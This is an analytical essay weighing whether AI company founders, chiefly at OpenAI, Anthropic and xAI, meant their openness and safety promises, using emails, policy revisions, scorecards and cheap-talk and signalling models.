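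Musk is a poor witness for the bait theory because he replied "Yup" to Sutskever's email, which counts against his claim to have been deceived about openness. When he sued, OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in a blog post to show that he had understood all along. The quotation in the main text ended with "share the science...", just before the part about recruitment, though the company also published the full email. Musk's reply is not evidence of what the founding researchers believed, since he and Sutskever didn't copy them in.

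A later email is more awkward for OpenAI. On 1 October 2022, Altman told the board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before the startup Stability or someone else did. Willison quotes him as saying that a release would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Openness here was partly a way to hold back competitors. Altman was probably being candid, since the board of a nonprofit had no obvious reason to be pleased by this. The email is still weak evidence about 2015, when OpenAI was itself a new effort looking for money.

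### What donors paid for

Altman and Brockman originally planned to raise $100 million. In November 2015 Musk told them they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. He suggested announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) reported receiving about $133.2 million in charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020, or 13% of the announced sum.

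OpenAI's founders probably weren't lying when they announced $1 billion in funding commitments, although OpenAI received less. They hadn't claimed to have the money already, and had said they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. Musk had told them, "This is real," and they had good reason to believe he could afford it. But Musk shares the blame if the announcement misled anyone, because he proposed the figure for how it would sound and it depended heavily on his willingness to keep paying. He ended up giving about $38 million, less than 4% of the billion, and OpenAI complained that he had withheld funding during the for-profit negotiations.

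Being a nonprofit could also bring in money. On 22 September 2017, Shivon Zilis told Musk that, according to Altman, Holden Karnofsky was "irked" by the move towards a for-profit. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and Altman thought Karnofsky might give substantially more, perhaps $100 million, if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. The day before, Altman had told Musk that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. The possible donation gave him a reason to be enthusiastic about it, and a reason to say he was even if he wasn't.

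When Brockman wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground", he was echoing Musk. OpenAI has published notes of a September 2017 call in which Musk says they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". Brockman's line sounds like an admission that morality was a fundraising device, but he wrote it just after Musk had threatened to reduce his involvement to near zero.

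The full email, on OpenAI's website, lists what keeping the high ground would take. OpenAI should try to remain a nonprofit, put more effort into safety than the "fig leaf" Musk had noticed elsewhere, and give governments unbiased advice. It should also "be perceived as" a place that provides a public good to researchers. Brockman understood the value of a good reputation, as an honest or a dishonest fundraiser would, because any charity that depends on goodwill has to think about how people see it. He also wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", which counts against a cynical reading of "perceived". He told Musk that the people they had approached had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments", so he could see which structure would raise more.

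Microsoft's Kevin Scott wondered about the donors that March because of plans for a venture selling AI training hardware and related services, according to the judge's order on FindLaw. He assumed that the donors had funded open research and would object to a closed company. His doubt is evidence of how a well-informed outsider understood "open", but not that Altman had hidden anything from the donors, because Scott didn't know what Altman had told them.

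On 25 March Zilis told Musk part of the plan, which was that Altman was considering letting large companies invest for a return capped at 50 times their money. Reid Hoffman, another founding donor, invested in the capped-profit company. It is unclear how much the other donors knew.

### Cheap talk

A founder can tell donors and recruits that he wants to benefit humanity without paying anything or committing himself to anything. Economists call such statements cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, showed that cheap talk can still inform a listener when the speaker and the listener want similar enough things.

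Suppose a founder's real commitment to openness is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A recruit can't see the number but wants to match his effort to it. The founder wants the recruit's effort to be slightly higher than that, by an amount b. Each of them loses the square of the difference between the recruit's actual effort and the effort he himself wants.

If b is 0.1, the founder can credibly send one of two messages: "fairly open" when his commitment is below 0.3, and "very open" when it is above. The recruit assumes the middle of the range and puts in an effort of 0.15 or 0.65. A founder at 0.3 would like an effort of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so he doesn't mind which message he sends. Founders below 0.3 do better with the first message and founders above it with the second, so nobody gains by lying. The recruit learns which range the commitment falls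 in, but he can't learn the exact number, because he would know that the founder had an incentive to inflate it.

In general, the dividing line is at 0.5 − 2b. As b grows, the line moves towards zero and more founders call themselves "very open". Once b reaches 0.25, the recruit learns nothing from what the founder tells him.

A founder who needs researchers for one year and plans to close the lab to outsiders after that has a larger b than one who needs to keep the same researchers for ten years, because researchers will leave when they find out the truth. So the same speech about openness deserves more trust from a founder whose staff can easily check it and quit. AI researchers were unusually able to do both in 2016, since Google and Facebook were eager to hire them.

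Staff can't check much when a founder's aims are vaguer, such as benefiting humanity. If 95% of sincere founders and 90% of insincere ones talk about such aims, hearing a founder do so gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.06 in favour of sincerity. Insincere founders want good staff as much as sincere ones do, so the better this language works, the more reason they have to copy it. Because both kinds of founder want good staff, learning that a founder used the language to recruit people is also very weak evidence about whether he believed it.

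### What mission language is worth

The language does seem to work. Vanessa Burbano ran two field experiments in online labour marketplaces for *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016). She recruited people for short jobs, told a randomly chosen group about the employer's social responsibility, and compared the pay people would accept. Those who were told asked for less. In the second experiment, the best performers gave up the most pay.

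Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a real data-entry company for *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019). They randomly varied the wage they offered job seekers and whether they described the work as serving a social purpose. The social message increased the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% rise in wages would have. It also attracted people who worked faster and more accurately.

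Neither experiment involved AI researchers, who commit to an employer for years and know a lot about their options. But OpenAI's founders expected a similar effect. Three days before the launch, Musk wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In his draft, he told readers that the pay was low compared with what others would offer but that "the goal and the structure are right".

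OpenAI initially offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year. Wojciech Zaremba, one of them, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook. The gap is only a rough measure of what the mission was worth to him, because the founding team also received stock in Y Combinator. OpenAI could not rely on the mission in place of higher pay for long. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his researchers large counteroffers, and OpenAI raised their salaries by $100,000 the next day. By January 2018, Brockman was telling Musk that OpenAI lost people "pretty much only on comp".

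### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Openness has an obvious appeal to researchers. Some critics think even a warning that a company's own product might kill everyone is very good advertising, because it makes the product sound powerful. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that predictions of doom are another form of hype. Others think the companies want to frighten governments into passing rules that small competitors can't afford to follow.

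In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, explained why he was both optimistic about AI and afraid of it. Dario Amodei answered a week later that harming startups was not Anthropic's aim and that the company had supported SB 53, a California AI safety law that exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its heaviest duties.

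The argument resumed in November, when Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude to automate much of a spying campaign. Senator Chris Murphy called for regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," and claimed they wanted to regulate open-source models out of existence. Earlier that year, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said Amodei thought AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an outrageous lie. LeCun and Huang had interests too, since Meta gave away models that such rules might have restricted and Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone.

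Critics have accused Anthropic of using AI's power as an excuse for regulation, and OpenAI of using it as an excuse to avoid regulation. In April 2026, when Altman was saying that superintelligence was so important that society needed a new "New Deal", Fortune reported that critics called OpenAI's policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Either accusation could be right. Since both companies describe AI as enormously powerful, we can only tell by looking at the rules each one supports.

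The charge of regulatory capture fits Altman's early proposals best. In May 2023, when OpenAI had the leading model, he asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable AI systems. Licences tend to protect companies that are already ahead. Two years later, when OpenAI had many more competitors, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". His interests had changed by then, though he may also have honestly changed his mind about how to regulate AI.

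The claim that AI companies back regulation to keep out competitors fits Anthropic's support for SB 53 less well. The law mainly makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which does little to keep out startups. However, Anthropic already published such plans, so it gave up little by supporting the law, and its support is weak evidence that its warnings are sincere.

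Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's prospectus played down the danger of AI, which counts against the simpler claim that warnings attract investors. If they did, the company should have emphasised them there. The warnings may appeal more to researchers and politicians. Even so, that wouldn't show whether Anthropic's founders believe them, since people can profit from saying what they think.

### Fears that came before the product

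Defenders reply that several founders voiced these fears before they had anything to sell. Shane Legg did so in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), two years before he co-founded DeepMind. He wrote that a superintelligent machine would have almost absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster. His better-known 2011 interview is weaker evidence because by then he had a startup, and people who worried about AI, such as Jaan Tallinn, were potential investors.

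Musk wrote on Twitter in August 2014 that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes", and told an audience at MIT that October that developing it was like "summoning the demon". He had no AI laboratory at the time, but he ran Tesla, which was introducing driver-assistance software. Fear of intelligent machines was unlikely to help him sell it.

In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Three months later he suggested to Musk that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and said they would "aggressively support all regulation". In June he advised holding back a planned letter on regulation until the laboratory had started, then releasing it with a message like "now that we are doing this". He expected more people to support it then. Altman had started to coordinate his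 warnings with his plans for the laboratory, but he had voiced his worry before he had a laboratory to promote.

In 2016, while at Google, Amodei and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which discusses accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. The paper deliberately avoids extreme scenarios, so it shows an interest in safety more than a fear of catastrophe. *Empire of AI* (2025), Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, recounts that before Amodei left to start Anthropic, he took very seriously the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation. He didn't yet have his own company to promote, although OpenAI was also raising money.

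These dates are strong evidence against the idea that the four men invented their fears to sell AI, since they voiced them years before they had a product. It is much harder to say whether they still feel the same way. According to *Empire of AI*, Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with Altman about how seriously to take the risk of catastrophe. If they judged him correctly, Altman's 2015 blog post is a poor guide to what he believed five years later.

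A long-held fear of AI can also benefit the person who holds it. Musk formed xAI on 9 March 2023. Thirteen days later he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI objected that it alone had a system at that level and so would have been the only company that had to stop. Musk had been warning about AI for more than eight years and probably meant what he signed, but he might not have signed a letter calling for xAI to stop while OpenAI continued.

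## What broken and revised commitments show

Founders may break a promise because they never meant it or because they changed their minds, so how a company dropped a promise is better evidence of sincerity than the fact that it did.

### Six questions to ask

1. What exactly did the company promise? Critics often quote a summary that is stronger than the original. Phrases like "seek to" and "when applicable" leave a company a lot of room, while a number or a date leaves much less.
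2. Who made the promise? A board can bind a company more firmly than the leader of one team can, and a promise may lapse when the one person who cared about it leaves.
3. What changed in the world? A founder who honestly changed his mind can usually point to something he learned after making the promise.
4. Did the company announce the change before or after making it? Staff and donors who hear beforehand can object or leave. A company that waits for a reporter to find out was probably hoping nobody would.
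5. Who gained? Almost every change benefits somebody, so this is weak evidence by itself, but a large gain is a reason to check the other answers carefully.
6. Did the company try cheaper ways of keeping the promise? If it couldn't afford the whole promise, it could often have afforded part of it.

Late announcements and untried alternatives are the most telling, because a founder who still cared about the promise would normally avoid both.

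### From "open source" to "distribute"

In its 2015 certificate of incorporation, OpenAI promised to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". According to OpenAI's court filing, the April 2020 version replaced this with a plan to "seek to distribute it for the public benefit when applicable". A company that sells access to a model through a website is distributing it, so the new wording fits almost any AI business.

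The original promise was weak, since OpenAI could keep it by trying to open-source its work and failing, and could decide for itself when the promise applied. OpenAI had also given some warning in its April 2018 charter, where it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing.

However, OpenAI became less open for money as well as for safety. According to the court order on FindLaw, in July 2019 it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to commercialise one of its models for a year, during which the model could not be open source. This was nine months before OpenAI changed its certificate. The exception was small, and the money paid for research, but donors who had read the charter would have expected secrecy only where openness was dangerous.

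OpenAI could also have released older models once they were no longer especially powerful. It published the full version of its language model GPT-2 in November 2019, then released no other downloadable language model until August 2025. By the summer of 2022, other groups had published models about as large as GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, so releasing GPT-3 must have posed little danger by then. In October 2022, Altman did propose releasing a model of GPT-3's ability, but partly to discourage competitors.

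Sutskever's January 2016 email shows that the founders always expected to share less as AI improved, so the retreat from openness is poor evidence that they lied in 2015. The licence and the unreleased models suggest that a policy they had justified on safety grounds gradually came to serve the business as well.

### A cap that kept rising

When OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money in 2019, it did not say how much they could take in total before the nonprofit received the excess. An OpenAI representative later testified that the total was "north of $250 billion". OpenAI also moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into the capped-profit company.

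Musk called OpenAI's cap on investors' returns illusory. It was too high to matter unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. But OpenAI's leaders had designed it for that case, because they thought AGI might produce more wealth than any existing company had. A founder who expected an ordinary business would have had little reason to adopt a cap, though it might have helped with recruiting.

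OpenAI had also said in 2019 that it expected later investors to accept lower multiples, and at first they did. The order on FindLaw gives the terms of Microsoft's three main investments:

| Agreed | Microsoft invested | Microsoft could receive up to | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |

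But from January 2025 the last of these limits was to rise by 20% a year. At that rate it would double in about four years and exceed $370 billion after ten increases. Few investments grow by 20% a year for long, so a limit that rises this fast may never affect the investor.

OpenAI abolished its caps on investors' returns when it restructured in October 2025. In May, Altman had told staff that the caps made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. The world had changed in that way, but if no company was going to dominate, the caps would rarely have reduced investors' returns, and OpenAI could have kept them at little cost. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had reserved the right to cut its planned investment by $10 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure, so at least one investor thought the old structure might matter.

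In return, the nonprofit received a stake in the new corporation worth far more than it had ever raised in donations. It gave up a claim that would have been worth much more only if OpenAI became enormously profitable, which was the outcome the founders had said worried them.

### Whether charity could have paid

OpenAI's main defence is that donors could not have paid for the computing power it needed, and the figures support this. OpenAI's reported donations for 2016 to 2020 averaged about $27 million a year, and Microsoft's first investment was more than seven times the five-year total. Musk himself told the other founders in 2017 that nobody would give a nonprofit $10 billion. The founders had learned since 2015 how much money they would need, which makes an honest change of mind quite plausible.

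But a shortage of donations explains only why OpenAI needed investors, not every term it gave them or the plan that Altman shared with Microsoft in February 2022. According to the order on FindLaw, one aim of the plan was to end the nonprofit's formal control so as to "mitigate private benefit risk". American law forbids charities to serve private interests, so a charity in charge of an increasingly commercial company might get into legal trouble. In 2019 OpenAI had presented the nonprofit's control as one of the main safeguards of its mission. It first publicly proposed ending that control in December 2024, and dropped the proposal in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

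Altman may have dropped the idea in 2022, or seen it as one of several options. If he still wanted it, he and OpenAI spent almost three years pointing to a safeguard that he hoped to remove. That would be better evidence of insincerity than the creation of the for-profit arm, which OpenAI announced at the time.

The defence also assumes that OpenAI had to stay at the frontier. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit founded in 2014, publishes its language models together with their training data, but they are well behind the best. OpenAI's founders could have made the same choice. They gave up the nonprofit form to stay in front, so staying in front evidently mattered more to them. But founders who thought they had to lead to make AI safe would have acted the same way as founders who simply wanted to win.

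### Twenty percent of what?

OpenAI's best-known broken promise on safety was to its Superalignment team, which it announced in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that about six people familiar with the team's work said the team had never received anything close to 20%.

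People often describe the promise as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, but OpenAI offered much less. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It then owed the team 20 units by July 2027, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If OpenAI had 400 units by July 2024, 5 units would have been just over 1% of its total. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team which reading was right, and that OpenAI might even have left most of the promised computing power for the fourth year.

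On a strict reading, OpenAI had not yet missed its deadline when the team broke up. But it's hard to believe that managers who intended to keep the promise would have behaved as the sources describe. The team repeatedly asked for extra chips between the quarterly budget meetings, and managers routinely refused, even though the team's total computing budget never came close to the promised 20%. Granting some of these requests would have been an easy way to make progress towards it. OpenAI also didn't announce any change to the promise or answer Kahn's request for comment.

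All the sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or shares. They disagreed about when the trouble started, which matters a good deal in judging OpenAI's sincerity. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever helped to dismiss Altman and then stopped working at the company after Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. If OpenAI kept its promise until Sutskever lost his influence, that would suggest the company's priorities changed. Managers who refused the chips from the first month probably either never planned to provide them or had not been asked before the announcement.

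Sutskever probably meant the promise, since he had chosen to lead the team that would benefit. The sources said he was the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over chips, so OpenAI's promise may have reflected only one founder's intention, which the people who controlled the budget didn't share.

### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Some people who follow Anthropic closely believe that it promised not to advance the frontier of AI and then advanced it. The claim rests mostly on private conversations. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong essay, said he had asked many Anthropic employees about the promise he thought the company had made. Many denied that the company had broken such a promise, and he called any such promises "potential" and "vague".

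*Core Views on AI Safety*, a March 2023 essay, is the closest Anthropic came to a written commitment to stay a little behind its rivals. Anthropic said it generally didn't publish research on making AI more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said it had finished the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 but had used it for safety research before releasing it. These statements expressed a wish and described past conduct, and Anthropic also argued that safety researchers need very capable models. A reader could still reasonably have concluded that the company would try to stay behind.

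In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told investors something different. In its pitch, Anthropic described plans for a model ten times as capable as the best then available and predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. A company might want both to lead and to avoid speeding up the whole field, but these aims conflict, and Anthropic stressed a different one to each audience within a few weeks. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 and advertised that the largest version beat competing models on most common tests.

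In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he admitted the conflict between leading the field and slowing it, writing that a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". AP (2026) reported on 5 November that an independent monitoring group had found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

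Amodei also conceded in a footnote that a company can improve its rivals' practices without being in front, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, used this concession to argue that if Anthropic can set an example from second place, it has less excuse for a strategy that also encourages everyone else to race. Anthropic had tried something like the second-place approach when it held back Claude in 2022, and then gave that approach up.

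All this makes a change of aim more likely than a lie. Anthropic held back a model when releasing it might have made the company famous, and OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year. But the investor pitch shows that the change was well under way by the time Anthropic published a statement that it did not want to speed up AI progress.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a much clearer case because the company published every version as the wording changed. In the first, from September 2023, Anthropic sorted AI systems into safety levels and promised stronger protections at each level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that this system required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

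| Version | Date | What Anthropic undertook to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause if its safeguards fell behind, except in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Neither train nor deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, though it might lower the requirements if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors |
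| 3.1 | April 2026 | The same, adding that it may consider pausing in other situations |

Version 3.4, from July 2026, made no further change to this part. Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December.

Anthropic had already made smaller changes. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, exempted the company from having to protect its third-level models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released the first model to which it applied that level of protection. It explained that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers at this level came mainly from other sources. That may be true, but a company that relaxes a rule about a week before having to follow it has probably found that it can't comply.

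Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defended the larger change by pointing to the company's competitors. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote of those recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An executive gave TIME the same reason, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

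The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had powerful competitors. Since then, mostly, governments had done less than it hoped and the race had become faster. Anthropic also admitted that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Version 2.0 already allowed it to lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without proper safeguards. It could have kept its promise until that happened, so its explanation doesn't fully explain why it dropped the promise when it did.

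Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has the risks under control. The promise therefore doesn't apply when several companies are close together and some are careless. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If so, Anthropic is very unlikely to be in the first situation, and the promise would apply only if all its competitors were careful.

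*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research, judging by the future models it expected. Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would have required security good enough to stop thieves working for a government. In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends roughly that standard for the industry and promises research projects, monitoring and reports for itself. The two thresholds aren't identical, but Anthropic dropped the stricter requirement less than nine months before it might have had to choose between meeting it and stopping.

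Critics can fairly say that Anthropic gained a lot from the change, since a compulsory pause would have been a serious problem for a company about to list its shares. But it made the change before any pause was due, announced the new policy on the day it took effect, and published the differences from the old one. It later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, Lotz reported, mainly to improve security and alignment, although nothing in the policy clearly required this.

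Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some conclude no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also read the old policy as a commitment to pause. The Effective Altruism Forum version of the LessWrong essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues instead that people should judge each revision on its merits, because if every change counts as a betrayal, companies will stop admitting mistakes and will promise less.

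This is a good argument about how to write policies, but it doesn't answer people who relied on the old one. The commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses passing the Sirens, and that he should hold the company to it. But a policy doesn't bind a company that can change it whenever the temptation is strong. The employees probably believed what they said, but Anthropic's leaders knew that the board could change the policy, and they were responsible for making sure the staff didn't oversell it.

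### Scoring companies against their promises

Individual cases like these are easy to cherry-pick. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is more systematic. It uses a detailed scoring guide to score sixteen companies' public disclosures against the eight commitments they had signed up to since July 2023. These commitments cover matters such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft.

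OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little over 50%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Wang and colleagues could only count what companies had published, so a company that kept a promise without saying so would score no better than one that ignored it. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so a zero doesn't mean that a company left its models unprotected. The choice of promises also matters a lot. OpenAI did very well, ranking first, on eight commitments it had made alongside its competitors, but according to its own staff it did badly on one it had made alone.

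Other scorecards measure how safe a company's practices are. For the winter 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, collected evidence on 35 indicators and asked outside experts to grade eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C and xAI a D. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI more intelligent than people. In July 2025, SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated companies' risk management and gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

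These grades are little evidence of sincerity, because a company can avoid breaking promises by making none, while one that promises a great deal can fall short and still do better than everyone else. They are more informative about xAI, whose founder has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone. A founder who fears AI and controls his own company should find it easier than most to do better than competitors on safety.

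xAI has also broken a promise with a date attached. In February 2025 it published a draft safety policy and said it would finish a revised one within three months, but it took about six. CNBC found that xAI had dropped its status as a public benefit corporation by May 2024 as well, and had not announced it. Musk was suing OpenAI over its departure from its charitable purpose for much of the time between the change and CNBC's report.

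### How words and practice drift apart

Companies can also break promises without anyone deciding to. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their official rules and departments because outsiders expect them. A school needs a curriculum and a hospital needs a safety committee to look respectable, whether or not these help anyone learn or recover. The official rules often get in the way of daily work, but managers would lose outsiders' trust if they dropped them. They therefore keep the rules and let daily work depart from them to stay efficient, which sociologists call decoupling. To maintain this, they keep goals vague, avoid close inspection and trust that everybody is doing their job.

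The promise to the Superalignment team fits this description well. A team leader announces that the team will get 20% of the company's computing power, but nobody defines the figure or checks it. Every quarter, the people who allocate the chips turn down a research project because a product launch is more urgent. Each refusal seems sensible, and after a year the company has broken its promise without anyone having decided to.

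Decoupling can start innocently and become dishonest. Once a founder learns that the team isn't getting its chips, he is misleading people if he keeps repeating the promise without providing the chips or announcing a change. Decoupling can also be deliberate, and the people who could close the gap between promise and practice are often the ones who benefit from it. James Westphal and Edward Zajac (2001) found that American companies were more likely to announce share buybacks and then not carry them out when the chief executive had more power over the board.

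The ethics board that Google promised when it bought DeepMind in 2014 may be another example. According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Musk hosted one of its meetings at SpaceX and concluded that the board was worthless. Google never announced who sat on it. This is weak evidence against DeepMind's founders, who had asked for the board and didn't control Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had spent years negotiating for more independence before Google ended the talks. They would hardly have done that if they had wanted the board only for show, though they may also have wanted independence for its own sake.

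### In defence of promising too much

In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), a paper on corporate social responsibility, Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen defend some gap between words and deeds. They argue that a company that describes itself as better than it is may improve as a result, because employees and critics can quote its ideals back at it and managers may start to feel bound by them. If the public punished every gap, companies would announce only what they had already done and would lose this pressure to improve.

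Saying that a statement was only an aspiration is a better defence of mission statements than of promises. When OpenAI's founders said they wanted AI to benefit everyone, nobody could have thought they had already achieved it. OpenAI's promise of chips to Leike's team was different, because the team needed to know how many it would get. A company also has to present an aspiration as one from the start, and can't call it a binding commitment while recruiting if it plans to call it an aspiration when it has to deliver.

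Anthropic has gone some way towards separating its firm commitments from its goals. Its policy now includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments", and it promises to grade its own progress. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one of these goals almost three months early. The goal was to build a method of finding holes in its protections against chemical and biological weapons that worked as well as everyone in its public bug-hunting programme combined. Because Anthropic both sets the goals and marks the results, an early success is only mild evidence of good faith. Promptly reporting a missed goal, without quietly making it easier, would be stronger evidence.

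## What costly commitments show

A founder who keeps a safety promise may have meant it, or may have found it easy to keep. Keeping it is better evidence of sincerity if it requires a sacrifice, because an insincere founder would often refuse to make one. But a large sacrifice isn't enough by itself to show sincerity, since founders also get something in return, such as good press, loyal staff and the trust of governments.

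### When a sacrifice is informative

The basic logic comes from *Job Market Signaling*, in which Spence (1973) asked how employers could pick out able workers if they couldn't observe ability. If able people find it easier to get a degree, and the extra pay makes a degree worthwhile only for them, employers can infer ability from the degree, even if the students learned nothing useful at university.

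Founders can reveal commitment in a similar way. Suppose an act requires a founder to give up something worth c and brings a reputation worth R. A founder who cares about the mission also values the act's benefit to it at v, and so acts if R + v is greater than c. An insincere founder acts only if R alone is greater than c. Observers can therefore tell the two apart only if c is between R and R + v.

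The table shows what happens when c is 200 and v is 100 (in millions of dollars, say).

| Reputation (R) | Committed founder's net gain | Insincere founder's net gain | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −50 | −150 | Neither |
| 150 | 50 | −50 | Only the committed founder |
| 250 | 150 | 50 | Both |

The sacrifice is 200 in every row, but observers learn something from it only when R is 150. When R is 250, insincere founders make the sacrifice too, because it is a good investment. When R is 50, even committed founders don't make it, so a founder who declines to make a sacrifice isn't necessarily insincere.

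Founders can also have mixed motives. One who cares a little about the mission, with a v of 30, would not act when R is 150, because he would gain 180 and lose 200. The act therefore separates founders who care enough to act from everyone else, including some who are sincere but not very committed.

R also depends on how suspicious people are. Suppose half of all founders are committed, the act costs 200, and a reputation for certain commitment is worth 250, but sceptical observers give credit only in proportion to the probability that a founder is committed. If every founder acted, the act would earn only 125, and insincere founders would lose money on it. If only committed founders acted, it would earn the full 250, and insincere founders would want to join in. Insincere founders break even when all the committed founders and a quarter of the insincere ones act. Four fifths of those who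 act are then committed, so the reputation is worth 200, and the act gives a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of commitment. If observers instead gave the full 250 to everyone who acted, all the insincere founders would act too, and observers would learn nothing from the act.

Nobody knows these numbers for a real founder, but the model shows that we need to estimate what he expected to lose and gain when he made the decision. An act that turned out to be very good publicity can still be strong evidence of sincerity if he had expected it to ruin him.

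### Publicity and patience

In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, Bénabou and Tirole (2006) analysed what happens when people do good partly out of generosity, partly for reward and partly to look good. Adding a reward or publicity makes observers less sure why someone did a good deed, so the person gets less credit for it. This loss of credit can offset some of the encouragement the reward provides, and can sometimes even reduce the number of good deeds. They also found that publicising one's own generosity can backfire.

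A founder's quiet sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than those announced in a press release. Anthropic's decision to hold back its first version of Claude in 2022 is a fairly good example, since few outsiders knew the model existed. But outsiders usually hear about a quiet sacrifice from the person who made it. Anthropic described this one in March 2023, when it was raising money and recruiting, and it may always have planned to do so.

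A long record of good behaviour is also weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. Behaving reliably builds a reputation, which even an untrustworthy person may want because he can exploit it later. Suppose an insincere founder could break his safety promises for a gain of $10 million in his company's first year or $50 billion in its tenth, and nobody would trust him afterwards. If he is patient, he will keep every promise for the first nine years.

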